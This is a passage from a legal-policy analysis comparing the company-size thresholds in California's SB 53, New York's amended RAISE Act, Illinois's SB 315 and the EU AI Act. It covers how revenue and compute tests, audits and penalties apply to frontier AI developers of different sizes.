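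The affiliate rule applies only to revenue, while the compute test counts only the computing the developer itself has used. Two companies in one group could perhaps split the training of a model so that neither used 10^26 operations alone. A court might well reject that, since SB 53 requires courts to interpret it liberally in line with its purposes, but a clause adding affiliates' computing together would have been safer.

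A developer's tier depends on its revenue in the preceding calendar year. A laboratory that trained a frontier model in 2025 and earned $300 million that year would stay in the lighter tier throughout 2026, even if its 2026 revenue passed $500 million in September and reached $700 million by the end of December. It would become a large frontier developer on 1 January 2027.

SB 53 has no grace period, so the laboratory needs a published framework on that first day. In this example it has had since September to prepare. The timing is harder for a company that expects to finish the year at about $500 million, since it may not know its exact revenue until it closes its accounts some weeks into January. Such a company would be wise to have a framework ready anyway.

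The release date also affects what the public learns about a model. The laboratory can publish just the basic report for a model it releases in December 2026, but must add summaries of its risk assessments if it waits until January. The framework required in January must also cover the December model, but the laboratory does not have to publish the missing summaries until it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of the old one.

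If the laboratory's revenue falls to $450 million in 2027, it leaves the upper tier in January 2028, even if its models have become more capable.

SB 53 does not require a company to tell the state which revenue tier it is in, so the Attorney General would have to ask a private company.

### How many companies are covered

*More on SB 53*, a critical newsletter post written before the bill passed, cites a NAICS Association count of about 9,100 U.S. companies with sales above $500 million in 2024. Hardly any of them have trained a frontier model. Brookings estimates that five to eight companies meet both the revenue threshold and the compute threshold of 10^26 operations. There seems to be no published estimate of how many companies meet only the compute threshold and so fall in the lighter tier.

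The number of developers in both tiers should rise as computing gets cheaper, because SB 53, unlike SB 1047, has no cost test. Many of the companies that newly pass 10^26 operations will have little revenue at first, so the lighter tier will probably grow faster than the upper one. The weak enforcement of the lighter tier's duties will then matter more.

Uncertainty about whether the bill covers companies that fine-tune other developers' models could make a much bigger difference. *More on SB 53* interprets the bill as placing no duties on a company that licenses someone else's frontier model and customises it. A reader objected in the comments that the definition of a frontier model counts the computing used in both the original training run and later fine-tuning, so the company doing the fine-tuning should arguably be credited with all of it.

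The newsletter's reading seems better. A frontier developer is a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing to exceed the threshold, and a company that fine-tunes a downloaded model has used only the computing for its own changes. But the wording could be clearer. Under the reader's interpretation, a supermarket chain that adapted an open frontier model for customer service would need a catastrophic-risk framework. The legislature surely did not intend that, since one of its findings refers to the "very most advanced" systems.

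### Revenue and danger

Critics object that revenue has nothing to do with risk. *More on SB 53* argues that a model trained with more than 10^26 operations "doesn't become safer because a lean startup trained it". The post describes the risks as small and no bill as preferable, but argues that legislators who believe such models could be catastrophic should want to know about all of them.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations made a similar argument to the legislature. In a letter quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they asked lawmakers to focus on "model risk, not developer size" and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of a small developer with a powerful model. The example doesn't fit the revenue test well. By public estimates, the DeepSeek models that had attracted attention by then used far less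 than 10^26 operations, so the compute threshold would have excluded them regardless of the company's revenue. The letter also gives the impression that SB 53 ignores frontier models from companies with revenue below $500 million, although the September amendments had just given those companies some duties. Trade groups whose members include the largest technology companies also have an obvious interest in ensuring that those companies aren't the only ones regulated.

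Still, the letter quotes a passage from the Working Group that is harder to dismiss. The Working Group thought that company-level thresholds might miss small developers of risky models and catch "massive, established companies in other industries that are simply exploring the use of AI".

The second error would arise if, for example, a bank with $20 billion in revenue, almost all from lending, trained its own general-purpose model with slightly more than 10^26 operations. The bank would be a large frontier developer from the moment training began, even though its AI department is small, because SB 53's revenue threshold applies to the whole company. An AI company with $400 million in revenue could have trained five such models, each more capable than the bank's, and remain in the lighter tier.

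*More on SB 53* acknowledges that this is unlikely to happen often. Frontier models are so expensive and difficult to build that banks and hospitals will almost certainly license them, with or without SB 53. At most, the law makes licensing slightly more attractive, which would help the companies that already sell such models.

SB 53 is not a heavy burden even for the bank. The bank has to write a framework and publish its assessments, and it already employs people who write risk policies for financial regulators. A test based on AI revenue would avoid the problem but require a definition of AI revenue, which would be very hard to write for a company that uses AI in its search engine, advertising and office software.

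The newsletter also points out that large buyers could outsource the regulated work to smaller, exempt companies. If the bank paid an independent laboratory to train the model, the laboratory would have only the basic duties and the bank would have none. SB 53 partly prevents this by accident, because the bank's payment counts as revenue for the laboratory. On the estimates given earlier, a single run of that size costs between $120 million and $560 million. One contract at the top of that range would take the laboratory's revenue above $500 million, but at the bottom it would need five in the same year. In either case, the full duties would start only the following January.

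Wiener and the bill's sponsors, the advocacy groups Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, wanted to regulate the companies best able to handle compliance. In the July analysis, Wiener describes the bill as focused on well-resourced companies at the frontier. In its September analysis, the committee adds that the tiers place the stricter duties on those companies while keeping basic reporting for everyone else. Even *More on SB 53* accepts the practical case based on compliance costs, and adds that sparing smaller companies could encourage new entrants to attempt very large training runs.

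Anthropic gave another reason in its letter of support: smaller companies "are less likely to develop powerful models". This is generally true, but the compute threshold already exempts companies that don't develop such models. The revenue tier only affects companies that have trained, or begun to train, a frontier model.

The case for the tier is therefore mostly about cost, but nobody in the legislative record seems to have estimated what a framework would cost a company with, say, $200 million in revenue. The cost is probably modest because SB 53 requires no outside audit and lets each developer set its own standards. That weakens the argument for the exemption, but it also means that crossing the $500 million threshold adds less cost than it would have under the July version, which required audits.

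In finding (n), the legislature acknowledged that future models from smaller or trailing developers "may pose significant catastrophic risk, and additional legislation may be needed at that time". *More on SB 53* took this as a near-admission that the exemption is provisional and advised companies to plan for it to shrink or disappear. The finding doesn't oblige anyone to act, though. The July draft would have required the Attorney General to tell the legislature when such a risk appeared, but legislators removed that duty along with the power to change the definition.

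### The yearly review and the proposals of November 2026

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the Department of Technology must advise the legislature on whether to update three definitions. The term "frontier model" should cover models at the frontier of development, "frontier developer" should cover companies that are themselves at the frontier, and "large frontier developer" should cover those that are "well-resourced". The department has to consider:

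- similar thresholds in international standards and federal law, adopting a federal definition where that suits SB 53's purposes
- the views of academics, industry, open-source developers and government
- whether a developer can tell before training or release that it will be covered
- how simple the test is to apply
- whether outsiders can check the answer

The word "well-resourced" allows the department to consider more than revenue. A laboratory that has just raised several billion dollars from investors is well-resourced even if it sells nothing, so the department could recommend counting capital or AI spending without departing from its instructions. Extending the full duties to a poor company with a dangerous model would be harder to justify, because the statute ties the upper tier to resources. Such a recommendation would go beyond the three definitions, and finding (n) treats the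 issue as a matter for a separate law.

Revenue does fairly well on these criteria. It is weakest on the last, because outsiders can't check a private company's sales, but spending and compute are hardly easier to check.

The department does not appear to have published its first report by late November 2026. The legislature does not appear to have changed the $500 million threshold, though it has changed some related law. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reported that in September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent AI audits, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of auditors.

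California may add more requirements. In November, Newsom released recommendations titled *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. The Government Operations Agency, which includes the Department of Technology, prepared them with outside experts. CalMatters reports that the document calls for mandatory testing by independent auditors, a power to order emergency shutdowns, incident reports within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and whistleblower protection for contractors and former employees. Two of these, outside audits and protection for contractors, resemble parts of SB 53 that legislators dropped in September 2025.

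Press accounts differ on who would have the new duties. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes baseline standards for "all AI companies". UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, relaying the Anadolu news agency, describes duties for major developers of advanced models. The difference would matter to companies with less than $500 million in revenue, which the revenue tier now spares some paperwork. If large developers had to accept continuous testing by licensed auditors, the same exemption would save smaller companies much more money and deprive the state of much more information about their models.

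The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts on them. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly after he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of Secure AI Project, urged Newsom and the legislature not to wait.

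## New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315: from training spending to revenue

New York and Illinois have both adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold. When New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025, the bill measured a developer's size by its spending on training. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators rewrite it, and the rewritten law uses revenue instead. Illinois adopted the same threshold in July 2026 but attached a more expensive duty to it, a yearly independent audit.

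### The RAISE Act of June 2025

The version that both houses passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), imposed duties only on "large developers". It defined these as companies that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models.

A large developer had to write a safety protocol, publish it with sensitive parts removed, keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. It could not deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from causes such as a biological weapon. The attorney general could seek a court order, or a fine of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

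Like SB 1047, the RAISE Act defined a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train. It also counted a model distilled from a frontier model, meaning a smaller one trained on its outputs, if the computing cost more than $5 million and the smaller model had similar capabilities to the larger one.

The $100 million total made a difference only to companies whose frontier models were all distilled, because a developer that had trained a frontier model from scratch had, by definition, already spent more than that. A start-up that spent $8 million distilling another company's model had trained a frontier model, but it would have needed 13 such models to become a large developer and have any duties.

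In practice, the distillation clause applied mainly to the largest companies' own smaller models. If a leading developer spent $20 million distilling its flagship into a cheaper version, the ban on unreasonably risky deployment covered that version too. The AI Alliance's *RAISE Act Campaign* warned of a chilling effect on open-source developers, start-ups and researchers. Few start-ups or researchers would have had duties under the bill, but they could still have suffered if a large developer decided not to release an open model. That was also the better objection to SB 1047.

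The $5 million floor let large developers distil models for less than that amount without new paperwork. At the earlier rate of $139 million for 10^26 operations, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24, less than 4 percent of the compute threshold. A commenter on *RTFB The RAISE Act*, a LessWrong post, thought the floor very important for keeping out, for example, a hedge fund that had trained $100 million of specialised models. That effect is less clear, because the bill added up only spending on frontier models, so most such models would not have counted towards the total anyway.

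The bill counted only the cost of final training runs, at published U.S. cloud rates, toward its $100 million threshold. It left out failed experiments and probably also what a developer paid for a larger model's outputs to train a smaller one. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs accounted for about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. At that ratio, a company would have spent about $1 billion on research computing before reaching the threshold. But the total never reset, so a company that crossed the threshold once would have stayed a large developer even if its business later shrank.

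Accredited colleges and universities were exempt to the extent that they were doing academic research. It didn't matter which state they were in.

Legislators had already softened the bill before passing it. The first print of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), from March, required yearly independent audits and protected employees and contractors who reported dangers. A company about to become a large developer would have had to publish a safety protocol before it started training. Fines were capped at 5 percent of the developer's total training cost for a first violation and 15 percent for later ones. The flat fines in the June bill match those percentages at a total training cost of $200 million, so they were harsher than the March draft for developers that had spent less and milder for those that had spent more. A developer that had spent $2 billion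 would have risked $100 million for a first violation under the March draft and $10 million under the June bill.

### Hochul's rewrite

A New York governor can agree to sign a bill in return for later changes, which the legislature passes separately as "chapter amendments". According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, Governor Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act unless legislators replaced its entire text with that of California's law, SB 53. Her opening proposal copied SB 53 almost word for word (City & State, 2025), and the talks at first seemed deadlocked because legislators could not accept so much weakening of the bill.

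In an approval message quoted by Berman and Oberfield (2025), Hochul complained that the bill imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". This fairly describes some duties, such as the requirement to implement "appropriate safeguards". But the complaint does not justify measuring developers by revenue, because the spending test was at least as specific as a revenue test.

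Industry lobbyists argued to the governor's side that state bills should match so that companies would know what to expect, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). The trade group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the agreement as a step towards "reducing patchwork policy".

A company saves money when both states require the same documents, because it can write one safety framework for both. A common threshold saves nothing for a company that both laws would cover anyway, and the law firm DLA Piper (2025) found it unclear whether any developer would fall under one law and not the other. The common threshold benefits companies that only New York's test would have covered, by exempting them from most of New York's law.

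After the signing, the sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, stressed what they had won back. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, Gounardes pointed to the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days in California, and to fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Bores said that the negotiations had "raised the floor" for AI safety laws. The new version nevertheless dropped the bill's ban on deploying unreasonably dangerous models, its requirement for safeguards and its rule on test records, and cut most of the value of its fines. The June bill also required developers to report the theft of a model's weights if it clearly increased the risk of critical harm. The new version adopts California's narrower rule, which requires a report only after someone has been hurt.

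### What survived

Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*. The original act was due to take effect 90 days after she signed it, which by a literal count was 19 March. The spending test may therefore have been in force for about a week, though nobody appears to have tried to use it.

Law firms disagree about what changed:

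- DLA Piper's comparison, from December 2025, includes the distillation test as a difference between New York and California. That was correct for the text Hochul had just signed but not for the amended law.
- Cooley writes that the original act required yearly audits and protected whistleblowers, and that the amendments removed both. Those provisions were in the March 2025 draft, and legislators had dropped them before the bill passed.
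- The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* counts the computing threshold among the additions, although the June bill already had one.
- Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* describes coverage as limited to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, which leaves out the lower tier.

The New York State Senate's amending bill, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (S 8828), repeals the whole earlier article and replaces it. The new article defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, whatever the training cost. It has no distillation test, and its revenue test for a large frontier developer is the same as California's. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

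The new law is also narrower because it covers only foundation models, which learn from broad data and can do a wide range of tasks. The June bill covered any AI model that passed its computing and cost thresholds, including one built only for biology. The new law would not cover that biology model, although Newsom's stated concerns when he vetoed SB 1047 included specialised models.

### Who moved in and who moved out

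The table applies both versions to seven invented developers operating in New York. Training from scratch costs $139 million per 10^26 operations with 16-bit numbers and $69 million with 8-bit ones, as in the earlier examples.

| Developer | June 2025 bill | Law from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory with a $278 million run of 2 × 10^26 operations and $40 million in revenue | All duties | Basic duties, no fines |
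| Laboratory with an $83 million run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations and $40 million in revenue | None | Basic duties, no fines |
| Retailer with the same $83 million run and $3 billion in revenue | None | All duties |
| Start-up with one distilled model that cost $8 million | None | None |
| Company with $120 million of distilled models, each costing over $5 million and none above 10^26 operations | All duties | None |
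| Private university in New York with a $150 million academic run | None | None |
| Private university in Massachusetts with the same run and over $500 million in revenue | None | All duties |

Among developers that train from scratch, the laboratory that spent $278 million gains most from the rewrite. The June bill would have made it a large developer as soon as it finished training, so it would have needed a safety protocol in place before deploying the model. Under the revenue test, a new company with no other business usually has to release a model before it can earn enough to be required to have a framework.

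The laboratory that spent $83 million previously had no duties and now has some. This corrects the main weakness of the cost test, which exempted larger amounts of computing as prices fell. But a company with little revenue faces no fine for breaching these duties.

A start-up that distils one model cheaply is exempt under both versions. The distillation change matters much more to large developers. They must publish a model report and risk summaries only for frontier models, and a distilled model seldom reaches the threshold of 10^26 operations. S 8828 counts the original training run and later changes to a model, but its wording does not clearly add the larger model's computing to the distilled model's total. A large developer can therefore release a distilled model almost as capable as its flagship without publishing either document.

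The university exemption is now narrower, covering only academic research by accredited colleges and universities in New York State. The law also exempts the Empire AI consortium, a public-private research partnership in the state, without limiting it to academic work. A private university elsewhere could easily receive more than $500 million a year from tuition, grants and hospitals, and would then be a large frontier developer if it trained a frontier model that people used in New York. Its laboratory could have hardly any sales and still have heavier duties than a company selling access to a comparable model. A state university might fall outside the law because the definition of a "person" seems to cover only non-governmental bodies. These cases are mostly theoretical while a frontier training run costs tens of millions of dollars or more.

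S 8828 also dropped the June bill's rule that a company buying all the rights to a frontier model took over the seller's duties. The amended law applies to whoever trained the model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that companies that only use, license or host other developers' models are not frontier developers. A company that buys a model outright and trains it no further probably isn't one either. If it also buys the developer, the two become affiliates and their revenues count together.

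### Illinois adds an audit

According to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. The law's definitions closely follow California's and New York's, with the same thresholds of 10^26 training operations and $500 million in revenue (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). It has no university exemption.

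The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as enacted, requires a large frontier developer to hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance with section 10, which covers the safety framework, the model reports, the summaries of risks from internal use and the ban on false statements. The auditor must have experience with people who understand frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result.

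The developer must let the auditor see unredacted documents, but can require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no notes. The auditor then reports on any material deviations from the law and on the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit requirement as a move from self-reporting to independent verification. An auditor checks whether the company followed its framework, but the company still decides how much risk the framework allows. The audit doesn't cover incident reporting or whistleblower protection because they are in other sections.

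The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and large developers must file a disclosure statement with the state from that date. The duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor start a year later. Model reports are due from 2027, so large developers must summarise risk assessments made under a framework that Illinois will not require until 2028. In practice, they will already have one for California.

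A developer that becomes large after the start of 2028 has 90 days before the audit duty begins. If its revenue passes $500 million during 2028, it becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2029 and must have a framework that day, and the audit duty starts on 1 April. If a company with revenue above $500 million begins training its first frontier model on 10 June 2029, its audit duty starts on 8 September. The law doesn't set a date for finishing the first audit. The 90 days run from when a developer "first qualifies", so a company that falls below the threshold and later rises above it again gets no second grace period.

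New York's March 2025 draft contained the same 90-day rule in almost the same words, but tied it to training spending. Illinois enacted the rule after New York's legislators had dropped it, and tied it to revenue instead.

### Is the same threshold now a steeper cliff?

An audit makes it more expensive to pass $500 million, so it strengthens the incentive to stay below. How far a company would go depends on what it would lose by selling less:

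revenue worth giving up = yearly cost of the extra duties ÷ profit on each extra dollar of sales

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of what an Illinois audit will cost, so these figures are only an illustration. If the framework and related paperwork cost $1 million a year and each extra dollar of sales brings 40 cents of profit, a company would give up at most $2.5 million in revenue to stay below the threshold. If an audit adds $5 million a year, that rises to $15 million. Even then, only companies that would otherwise have revenue between $500 million and $515 million would have a reason to stay below the threshold. A company that grows from $400 million to $700 million in one year would not. The combined $6 million is about 9 percent of the $69 million that a training run of 10^26 operations costs with 8-bit numbers.

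Delaying a sale from December to January would cost a company less than giving it up. A company expecting $505 million in revenue could avoid a year of audits by delaying $6 million of deliveries, if accounting rules let it book that revenue later. The delayed sales would count towards the next year's total, so a growing company could rarely do this twice.

New York and Illinois also charge large developers "pro rata" shares of the regulator's costs, but neither law specifies whether the shares depend on size. If the shares are equal, and if Brookings' estimate of five to eight large developers in California holds elsewhere, a company with $510 million in revenue would pay between an eighth and a fifth of those costs, the same as a company a hundred times larger. Basing the shares on revenue would remove most of the jump in what a company pays when it becomes a large developer.

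An audit also carries risks that are harder to express in dollars. If the auditor finds that a company has broken its own framework, the finding becomes public and can support a fine of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation. Companies with good controls have little to fear from this, but it could give careless companies, which most need checking, more reason to stay below $500 million. Few of them are likely to be close enough to the threshold to act on it.

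The audit requirement also makes the carve-out worth more to smaller developers. Besides some writing and risk assessment, an exempt company avoids a yearly audit fee and the senior staff time an audit takes, so the cost argument for an exemption is more convincing than it was in California. The state also gives up more, because nobody independent has to check a smaller developer's work. Extending the audit to these companies would not help much unless the framework duty were extended too, because an auditor would otherwise have little to check beyond a basic model report and the company's public statements about risk.

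### Duties without fines below $500 million

Both laws leave some duties with frontier developers whose revenue is at or below $500 million. These are the duties and penalties that apply to them:

| Subject | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Basic report on each new frontier model | Yes | Yes |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Same |
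| Ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on retaliation against safety staff who raise concerns | Not in the act | Yes |
| Safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | No | No |
| Independent audit | Not in the act | No |
| Disclosure statement and share of the regulator's costs | No | No |
| Civil penalty | None | None |

On paper, New York now imposes some duties on frontier developers whose training spending was too low for the June bill to cover them. But the penalty clauses in New York and Illinois, like California's, apply only to large frontier developers. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the penalties without mentioning this limit, so a smaller developer relying on it might think it could be fined.

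In California, the limit may have been an accident of late drafting. That explanation is less plausible for Illinois, where legislators added missed audits to the list of violations but still applied the list only to large developers. They may have wanted to spare smaller companies, or they may equally have worked from the other states' texts without considering which developers were left out.

Illinois's clause also sets no fine for retaliating against an employee, even at a large company, and the act creates no private right to sue. An employee would have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act, which SB 315 leaves in force. In California, an employee can sue a frontier developer of any size under SB 53.

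New York's attorney general might be able to use another statute, Executive Law section 63(12), which allows court action against repeated or persistent illegality in business. It would work better against a company that never publishes its model reports than against one that hides a single incident. The June bill had let the attorney general seek a court order for any violation, but S 8828 removed that power.

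The disclosure statements solve one problem that California has, because they require large developers to identify themselves to the state. New York and Illinois will each publish a list of the developers that have filed. Private companies must also name owners with stakes of 5 percent or more, which should help officials work out whose revenue counts. But smaller frontier developers don't have to file, so unless one reports an incident, the state may not learn that it has trained a frontier model until the company announces it.

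New York's new oversight office, part of the Department of Financial Services, has some power to change this. It can write rules and consider additional reporting requirements, and this authority is not limited to large developers. It could perhaps ask every frontier developer to register, but it cannot change the $500 million threshold or extend the fines to smaller companies. Starting in 2028, it must report every year to the governor and legislative leaders, and it can recommend those changes in its reports.

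## The EU AI Act: lighter procedures for small firms, no exemption for the most capable models

The European Union's AI Act has no equivalent of the American revenue tier. A developer with €1 million in sales has the same duties for a highly capable model as one with €10 billion. The Act gives small firms shorter forms, lower fees and smaller fines, but most of these provisions are outside the part of the law that covers highly capable models.

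The Act regulates models and systems separately. A general-purpose model is the kind that underlies products such as ChatGPT. A system is a product built on a model, and it counts as high-risk if, for example, an employer uses it to screen job applicants. Most of the relief for small firms applies to high-risk systems, but the duties most like those in the American frontier laws apply to general-purpose models.

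### How a model comes to pose systemic risk

The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". A model is in this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act presumes once its training has used more than 10^25 operations in total. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the text in force since July 2026, keeps that figure.

At the 16-bit rate used earlier, a training run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 was already above this threshold in 2023. The EU presumption therefore applies to models far behind today's best, and to companies much smaller than any that the American state laws cover.

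A provider (a developer that puts a model on the EU market under its own name) must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. The two weeks can therefore start before training ends.

The provider may argue in its notification that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the argument has to rest on the model's capabilities. A developer could try to show that a large training run went badly and produced a model no better than much smaller ones, but having few employees would not help its case. Article 52 does not suspend any duties while the Commission considers the argument.

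The Commission can also designate a model that used less computing if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XIII* include the number of parameters, the training data, the computing used, benchmark results and the number of users, but not the developer's revenue or headcount. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once it has at least 10,000 registered business users there.

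After a designation, the provider must wait at least six months before asking the Commission to reconsider, and the request must give new reasons. If the Commission refuses, the provider must wait another six months.

Designation lets the EU cover a capable model that was trained with little compute, which the American state laws cannot do. But it is slower than the compute-based presumption, which applies automatically, because the Commission first has to notice the model and collect evidence about it.

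The Commission can also change the 10^25 figure without a new law. Its decision takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. California's legislators removed a similar power from SB 53 before passing it.

The compute threshold is therefore the closest thing the EU has to a size carve-out for model developers. Raising it to 10^26 would put many smaller companies below it at once. If it stays the same, more of them will cross it each year as computing gets cheaper.

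### One set of duties for every provider

Article 53 applies to all providers of general-purpose models. They must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to make it misbehave
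- assess and mitigate systemic risks
- report serious incidents without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack

Neither article exempts firms based on revenue or headcount, as the full text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

In California, a laboratory with $40 million in revenue that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations has only the basic duties of the lighter tier. If it offers the same model in the EU, it must also test the model for serious risks, reduce them and secure the weights. If the training run had taken 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of about $42 million, none of the three American state laws would apply, but the EU duties would be the same.

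Some exemptions help small developers but do not depend on size. A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and architecture public, does not have to prepare the documentation for regulators or other companies unless the model poses systemic risk. The Act also excludes models developed and used solely for scientific research. This exclusion depends on the model's purpose rather than the kind of institution that built it, so it avoids the odd results of New York's university exemption.

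A provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative there before releasing a model. The only exception is for open-source models without systemic risk. Appointing a representative is another fixed cost for a small foreign company.

Most small AI companies adapt other companies' models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* points out that not every modification creates a new model under the Act. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that fine-tunes a model generally counts as a new provider only if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, a third of that compute costs about $4.6 million at the 16-bit rate. Few small companies spend that much on fine-tuning, so this rule probably spares more of them from the model duties than any provision about company size.

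### Relief for SMEs and small mid-caps

A small or medium-sized enterprise (SME) has fewer than 250 employees and either an annual turnover of up to €50 million or a balance sheet total of up to €43 million (European Parliament, 2026). The balance sheet total is the value of everything the company owns.

Small mid-caps are companies that have outgrown the SME class but have fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet total of up to €129 million. The AI Act had no provisions for them until the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that simplifies parts of the Act. The European Parliament approved the final version on 16 June 2026. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

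The table shows the relief each class now gets.

| Measure | SME | Small mid-cap |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified technical documentation for high-risk systems | Yes | Yes |
| Quality management in proportion to the company's size | Yes | Yes |
| Simplified version of some quality management elements | Yes, if it has no partner or linked companies | No |
| Priority access to national sandboxes | Yes | No |
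| Priority access to an EU-level sandbox | Yes | Yes |
| Free access to sandboxes | Yes, apart from exceptional costs | Not guaranteed |
| Lower fees for assessing high-risk systems | Yes | No |
| Lower maximum fine for prohibited uses of AI | Yes | No |
| Lower maximum fine for other breaches involving AI systems | Yes | Yes |
| Exemption from the duties for general-purpose models | No | No |
| Lower maximum fine for breaches of those duties | No | No |

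The Commission must design the simplified documentation form for small companies, and outside assessors must accept it. The form saves writing time, but the system still has to meet every technical requirement. Likewise, a company may run a smaller quality management system (its internal procedures for design, testing and complaints), but only if it keeps the "degree of rigour" the Act requires.

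Before the Omnibus, only microenterprises, which have fewer than ten employees, could simplify parts of their quality management. All SMEs can now do so unless they have partner or linked enterprises. Under EU rules, an industrial investor with a 25 percent stake usually counts as a partner. A start-up with 40 employees could therefore lose this relief if an engineering firm with 100 employees owned 30 percent of it, even though the start-up would still be an SME.

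A sandbox is a programme in which a company tests a product under a regulator's supervision. If the company follows the agreed plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith, the authorities cannot fine it for breaches of the Act, though it remains liable for harm to others. Member states must have at least one sandbox running by August 2027.

The Commission's AI Office may set up another sandbox at EU level for the systems it supervises. These include products whose maker also developed the underlying model, so a small laboratory could enter its chatbot. But the Act provides sandboxes only for systems, not models, and a laboratory with a systemic-risk model would still have to comply with Article 55.

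Article 62 still gives only SMEs priority access to national sandboxes. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) lists priority access to sandboxes among the measures that now extend to small mid-caps, but this is true only of the possible EU-level sandbox.

A separate EU law may soon create a broader class of small mid-caps. A company would qualify if its turnover was no more than €200 million or its assets were worth no more than €172 million, as long as it employed fewer than 1,000 people. Negotiators reached a provisional agreement on the law in June 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *European Parliament announces agreement on simplified rules for small mid-cap companies* (2026). As of July, the full Parliament had yet to vote and was expected to do so in the autumn, according to MLex's *New 'small mid-cap company' category backed by EU lawmakers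 in committee* (2026).

The AI Act takes its definition of a small mid-cap from a 2025 Commission recommendation, so the broader limits would not automatically apply under the Act. A company with 900 employees could count as a small mid-cap under financial markets law but as a large company under the AI Act.

### Which staff and sales count

Like the American state laws, the EU's SME recommendation counts the companies in a group together. It adds to a firm's own figures all the staff and sales of companies that control it or that it controls, and a proportionate share for partners with stakes of 25 percent or more. Venture capital funds can usually own up to half of a start-up without affecting its size class.

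The recommendation also moves a company into a larger size class only after it has exceeded a limit for two consecutive accounting periods. In California, one year of revenue above $500 million triggers the full duties the following January.

The AI Act refers only to the article of the SME recommendation that sets the limits. The rules on groups and on the two-year delay are in later articles, so how they apply under the Act is slightly unclear. A court would probably read the recommendation as a whole, because otherwise a multinational could put its AI work in a small subsidiary and claim relief meant for start-ups.

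### Lower fines for systems but not for models

Article 99 sets the maximum fines for breaches involving AI systems. These are €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover for prohibited uses, €15 million or 3 percent for most other breaches, and €7.5 million or 1 percent for giving regulators misleading information. The higher of the two amounts applies to large companies and the lower to SMEs. The Omnibus extended the lower amount to small mid-caps, except for prohibited uses.

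The Omnibus made the jump in maximum fines for ordinary breaches smaller, and growing companies now face it later. Previously, the maximum rose from €1.5 million to €15 million when a company outgrew the SME class at a turnover of €50 million. It now rises gradually to €4.5 million at a turnover of €150 million, then jumps to €15 million when the company leaves the small mid-cap class. For prohibited uses, the maximum still jumps from €3.5 million to €35 million when a company outgrows the SME class.

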